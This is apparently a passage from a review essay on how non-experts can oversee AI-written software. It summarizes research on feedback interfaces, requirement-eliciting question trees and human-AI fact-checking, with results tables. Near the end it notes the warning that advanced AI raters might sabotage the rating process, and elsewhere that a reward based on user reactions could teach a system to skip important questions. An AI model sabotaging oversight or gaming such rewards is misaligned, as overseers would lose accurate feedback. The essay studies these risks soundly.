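Terry and colleagues developed these categories by connecting earlier research on AI alignment and interface design. They use existing systems to show how to apply the categories, but don't test whether any technique works. The categories are useful because they separate benefits that experimenters often mix together. For example, people who edit a plan may get better programs because the AI system has a better description of what they want, without becoming better at noticing when it hasn't followed the plan.

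In *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, Shi (2026) looks at the interfaces through which people give feedback for training. His reference model has five stages:

1. *Data sampling*: the system chooses which outputs to show.
2. *Visual transformation*: it turns them into something easier to judge.
3. *Interactive display*: it lets people open up the details.
4. *Analysis and interaction*: people explore and compare.
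5. *Feedback*: they choose, rank or rate, and developers use the answers to train the model.

Shi notes that comparing two raw versions of a program may be too demanding, because people would have to read and run both. His table of six existing interfaces includes none for judging code. One of them, DxHF, splits two written answers into separate claims and links the claims that match. A similar display for code could link matching behaviours in two apps.

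The fifth stage connects checking to safety. An owner who approves a faulty app harms mainly herself and her customers. But if developers train the next model on thousands of such approvals, it may produce more of the faults that owners don't notice. An interface that helps people find faults could therefore improve both individual decisions and training, though Shi doesn't test this. He also suggests that language models could summarize long outputs and mark possible problems, which would save effort but make people depend on another model's judgment.

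### A tree of small decisions

Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, apply the idea directly to non-experts who want a website. Their system asks many small questions before any coding begins:

1. It turns a short request into a tree with five main branches: overview, core functions, general requirements such as security, business rules and user experience.
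2. At the end of each branch, it asks the user to choose or rank a few options. She can also answer "don't care" or "don't know".
3. It summarizes her answers and revises the rest of the tree to fit them.
4. When no questions remain, it writes a *product requirements document*, a detailed description of what the website should do.

For example, a person who wanted a university website ranked quick access to information as the most important goal and access to internal systems as the second. Later questions could then focus on those goals.

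To test the system, Zhou and colleagues collected 37 real websites and had language models write a requirements document for each, representing what the user wanted. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, simulated a non-expert who knew these requirements but began with only a vague request. A third model then scored the share of the hidden requirements that the new document satisfied.

| Model writing the document | Coding tool, no questions | Ordinary conversation | Tree of questions | Gain over conversation | Gain over no questions |
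|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 | 33% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 | 9% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 | 54% | 19% |

Zhou and colleagues highlight a 54% improvement, the largest of the three. *Steering LLMs to Assist Humans via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, the version listed by the machine-learning conference ICML, repeats this figure. The figure compares the tree with an ordinary conversation, which did worse than asking no questions at all. The tree did better in every comparison, but a user of Claude would have gained very little from it.

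Zhou and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.5 build websites from the documents. When the same model judged the finished sites, it scored those based on the tree 0.656 and those based on no questions 0.338. Human judges, who looked only at sites that ran successfully, scored them 0.520 and 0.453. The gain was much smaller with human judges, which is a good reason to be cautious about the scores in the table, all of which came from a model.

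Zhou and colleagues tested the system with only one real non-expert, whom they hired to work through ten cases with GPT-5. The documents improved as the person answered more questions, but this test didn't include a comparison with another method. The person also worked from requirements the researchers supplied, so the study doesn't show how well the system would draw out someone's own wishes.

One of these conversations shows how that could go wrong. The system asked technical questions about a tool for monitoring website speed, and the person replied, "Don't understand." It then offered simpler choices, most with a recommended answer, and she accepted the recommendation for two out of three. Accepting a recommendation is a sensible way to get past a question she can't answer, but the system learns nothing about what she wants. A document full of accepted recommendations could look like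 a record of her decisions when it is mostly the model's guesses.

The researchers then trained the system to ask better questions, using a reward that fell whenever the simulated user answered "don't care". This raised the average score only from 0.527 to 0.536. Adding rewards based on the hidden requirements raised it to 0.559. The first reward is another form of training on the user's reactions, and it could teach the system to avoid dull but important questions, such as what should happen to customers' data after they close their accounts.

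The tree mainly addresses what Terry and colleagues call specification alignment. Zhou and colleagues say their work doesn't fully study supervision of the code itself, and they didn't measure hit rates or false alarm rates. Even with a perfect requirements document, the owner would still need to check whether the website follows it.

### Should people do the checking at all?

Prasad and colleagues, who built pick, argue that responsible use of generative AI requires people to stay involved. Users may describe a task unclearly or not understand the language of the output, and both they and the model may have misconceptions. Better models would help with some of these problems, but only users can settle what they meant. If a shop owner asks for a program that sends a reminder to everyone who hasn't ordered for a year, even a brilliant programmer wouldn't know whether the owner counts a cancelled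 order.

The weakness of this position is that people make mistakes too, which is why pick has to tolerate wrong answers from its users. People also have limited patience, so Prasad and colleagues want the human role to be moderate as well as meaningful.

The other option is to have AI systems do most of the checking and ask people only where they improve the result. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this on fact-checking, using 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini that careful human raters had already marked as accurate or inaccurate. An AI system researched each sentence online and rated it 50 times. Its final answer was the most common rating, and its confidence was the share of usable ratings that agreed. For the 280 sentences where that share was 62% or lower, the researchers used a majority vote of online participants instead.

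| Who rated the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Individual people | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of people | 80.6% |
| AI system alone | 87.7% |
| AI system, with people rating the 280 least certain sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, but people also saw search results and quotations the AI system had found | 91.3% |

On those 280 sentences, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI system 60.5%. The difference is about 30 sentences, or 1.6% of the total, which accounts for the rise from 87.7% to 89.3%.

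When people saw the AI system's verdict and reasoning, they did better on sentences it had judged correctly but significantly worse on those it had misjudged. When they saw only search results and quotations, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI system was right and did not fall when it was wrong. The quotations came word for word from web pages, so the AI system couldn't invent them, though it could choose them badly. Running an app and showing the owner the result would be a similar kind of help.

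When Jain and colleagues later tested people with more practice, search results and quotations no longer helped significantly. Unaided individuals scored 82.7%, and seeing the AI's verdict with its reasoning and confidence made people less accurate. Practice probably also explains part of the 91.3%, because that experiment was open to people from the earlier rounds. The combination of people and AI reached 90.3% when the raters were practised but unaided. The researchers also chose the confidence threshold and measured accuracy on the same sentences, which may make the gains look slightly larger than they would be on new ones.

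The participants were not specialists in fact-checking, so this is evidence about ordinary people, but not about code. Someone checking a fact can often find the answer on a reputable website, but an app owner can't look up how her app's discount should work.

Sending people only the uncertain cases also leaves the AI system's confident mistakes uncorrected. The system was right about 92% of the time on the other 1,638 sentences, which leaves roughly 125 errors that no person would see, or about three quarters of the errors that remain in the best result. For generated apps, these could well include the faults that matter most to the owner. An AI reviewer might report with high confidence that a booking form works, and have no reason to ask the owner about past dates because neither she nor the writing model had mentioned them.

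Jain and colleagues think some human involvement will remain necessary, because human values keep changing and people are by definition the authority on their own preferences. They also warn that advanced AI systems might sabotage the rating process, so nobody should fully trust an AI rater without better ways to supervise it. They therefore disagree with Prasad and colleagues mostly about how much people should check and when a system should ask them.

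For a non-expert, that suggests giving AI systems and conventional software the questions whose answers don't depend on her, such as whether strangers can read the orders, and asking her about the ones that do. Recognizing which questions depend on her is difficult. A reviewer's confidence measures doubt only about the answer to a question somebody has asked. Disagreement between candidate programs can reveal a question nobody asked, such as whether a cancelled order counts, but only if at least one program treats cancelled orders differently from the others.
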